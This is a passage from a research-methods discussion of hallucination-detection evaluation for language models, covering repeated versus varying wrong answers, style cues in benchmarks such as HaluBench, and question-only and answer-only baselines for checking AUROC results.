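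LongFact's prompts lead a model to add details beyond the facts it can state reliably, and many of those details are likely to be borderline cases. Uncertainty scores then differ less between right and wrong details, which fits the 70B model's detection scores of about 0.71.

Differences between topics can raise scores, because a detector can do better on a pooled test by recognising obscure topics. On Explain, whose prompts are open requests like LongFact's, a detector given only the question text scored 0.69. The grader judged whole answers without a reference or search results, and passed only those with no errors. The score may be quite different for single claims on LongFact.

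### Wrong answers that repeat and wrong answers that vary

Even within one question set, an average score can hide two different groups of errors. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers to each question and examined the questions for which no sample contained the correct answer. They called an error a "ghost" if at least two samples agreed and "flickering" if all three differed. One model answered "baseball" three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, though he plays football. It gave three different wrong answers when asked who composed "The Mission".

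The researchers tested four models on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each AUROC compares one group of errors with the questions the model got right at least once.

| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that repeat | 67% | 63% | 65% |
| Disagreement between answers, repeated errors | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
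| Disagreement between answers, varying errors | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Differences in wording, repeated errors | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Differences in wording, varying errors | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Darshan and colleagues point out that the gap in the two disagreement rows is largely circular, because agreement between answers also defines the groups. The wording rows use all the words of each response and a different calculation. Across all models and datasets, the gap on this measure was 0.13 to 0.29, smaller than the raw gap of 0.35 to 0.46 but always in the same direction.

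Both measures still rely on the samples that defined the groups. In a stricter check on one model, the researchers used nine samples per question to form the groups and nine others to score them. The gap in wording was 0.31 on TriviaQA and 0.14 on HotpotQA, but only 0.07 on PopQA. With a measure based on meaning, the PopQA gap was only 0.02. This check used only 50 questions per dataset, so the PopQA result is inconclusive.

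The choice of comparison group also lowers the scores for repeated errors. A question counts as correct if at least one of its three answers is right, so the comparison group includes questions with two wrong answers and a lot of disagreement among the answers. A repeated error can look more consistent than these, which helps explain why some AUROCs are below 0.5.

The overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by their shares of the errors. For Llama on TriviaQA, disagreement between answers scores 0.67 overall. If only 30% of Llama's errors were repeated, as with Dream, another of the models, the overall score would be 0.81 with no change in either group's score. A study could report that increase as an improvement in the detector.

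The mix of repeated and varied errors depends heavily on the model that answers. LLaDA and Dream both build an answer by refining it over many steps, yet LLaDA repeated the same wrong answer in 65% to 77% of its errors, compared with 16% to 30% for Dream. Of the 347 questions both models got wrong, LLaDA repeated itself while Dream varied on 181, and the reverse happened on only 17. When asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

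These shares also depend on the rule for deciding whether two answers agree. Requiring each answer to imply the other reduced the share of repeated errors for LLaDA on PopQA from 65% to 20%. The gap between the groups remained under both rules, so it is better established than the size of either group.

Some repeated errors can be detected without comparing samples. For LLaDA and Dream, a classifier that used the steps of individual answers scored 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors. It scored higher on varying errors in all six tests, although for Dream the difference was statistically significant only on PopQA.

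### Answers written to be wrong

Some tests avoid grading by pairing each question with ready-made right and wrong answers, but the two kinds of answer may differ in style. HaluBench contains 14,900 answers that are either supported or unsupported by a supplied text. It tests faithfulness to that text rather than world knowledge, but differences in style can arise in any test with ready-made errors.

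Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, trained a simple classifier on HaluBench answers alone, without the questions or supporting text. It counts words and pairs of words, and gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection. It reached an AUROC of 0.84.

About two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, in which a language model was asked to write the hallucinated answers. The correct answers in this part are mostly short names, and the hallucinated ones are long sentences, so a detector that uses only answer length scores 0.97 on it.

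The researchers then kept equal numbers of right and wrong HaluEval answers at every length, which left 1,108 of the original 10,000. The score from length alone dropped to 0.50 on these answers, and the word-based classifier's score dropped to 0.66 on the whole filtered collection. Their activation-based detectors still scored between 0.79 and 0.88, so they had learned more than wording.

Tests that use ready-made errors overstate how well a detector would find natural ones, because the detector can learn the writer's habits. In ordinary use, one model produces both the right and the wrong answers in the same style, often in the same paragraph. Perplexity can also mislead, because a model may assign low probability to someone else's text when the phrasing is unfamiliar, whether or not the text is true. A detection score based on perplexity may not carry over to sentences the model wrote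 itself.

*PARALLAX* (2026) found that, on tests with ready-made answers, a baseline that used only the text of the responses scored 0.69 to 0.98 and accounted for 81% of the variance in the detection methods' AUROCs. The same baseline was at chance on answers that the models generated during the test.

Natural answers can also contain such clues. Volodichev and colleagues found that their word-based classifier scored 0.73 on RAGTruth's question-answering data, where hallucinated answers tend to be longer. Using natural errors removes the habits of someone writing errors on purpose, but an answer-only baseline is still necessary.

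### Checks for question style

A question-only baseline should use the same training questions, labels and split as the detector. It should also use a strong text model, because a weak one can make the question appear less informative than it is. Untrained methods such as perplexity need this comparison too, because their scores can rise on difficult topics.

An answer-only baseline can use word frequencies and length. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares its probes on 7,227 TriviaQA questions with a baseline that combines question and answer features, using 100 word features from each and the length of each. If a probe barely beats such a baseline, the activations it reads may contain little information beyond the wording.

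A detector that beats the baselines may still rely on question type, so researchers should also calculate AUROC within each type. Useful groups include yes/no questions, dates, names and broad subjects.

The strictest form of this check compares right and wrong answers to the same question. It requires sampling several answers to each question and keeping the questions that the model gets right only some of the time. A question-only detector then scores exactly 0.5. Obeso and colleagues removed these questions from their TriviaQA test, so this check needs a new sample. It also misses errors that the model repeats every time, because there is no right answer to compare them with.

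Testing a detector on an unseen question style can show whether it depends on clues in its training set. Researchers could train a detector on trivia, then test it on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and LongFact without further training. A drop in its score may come from lost clues, unfamiliar wording or harder errors, so they should also train a second detector on the new style. If the second detector does much better on the same test, the errors are detectable and the first detector failed to transfer. If both do badly, the new style is probably hard or poorly labelled.
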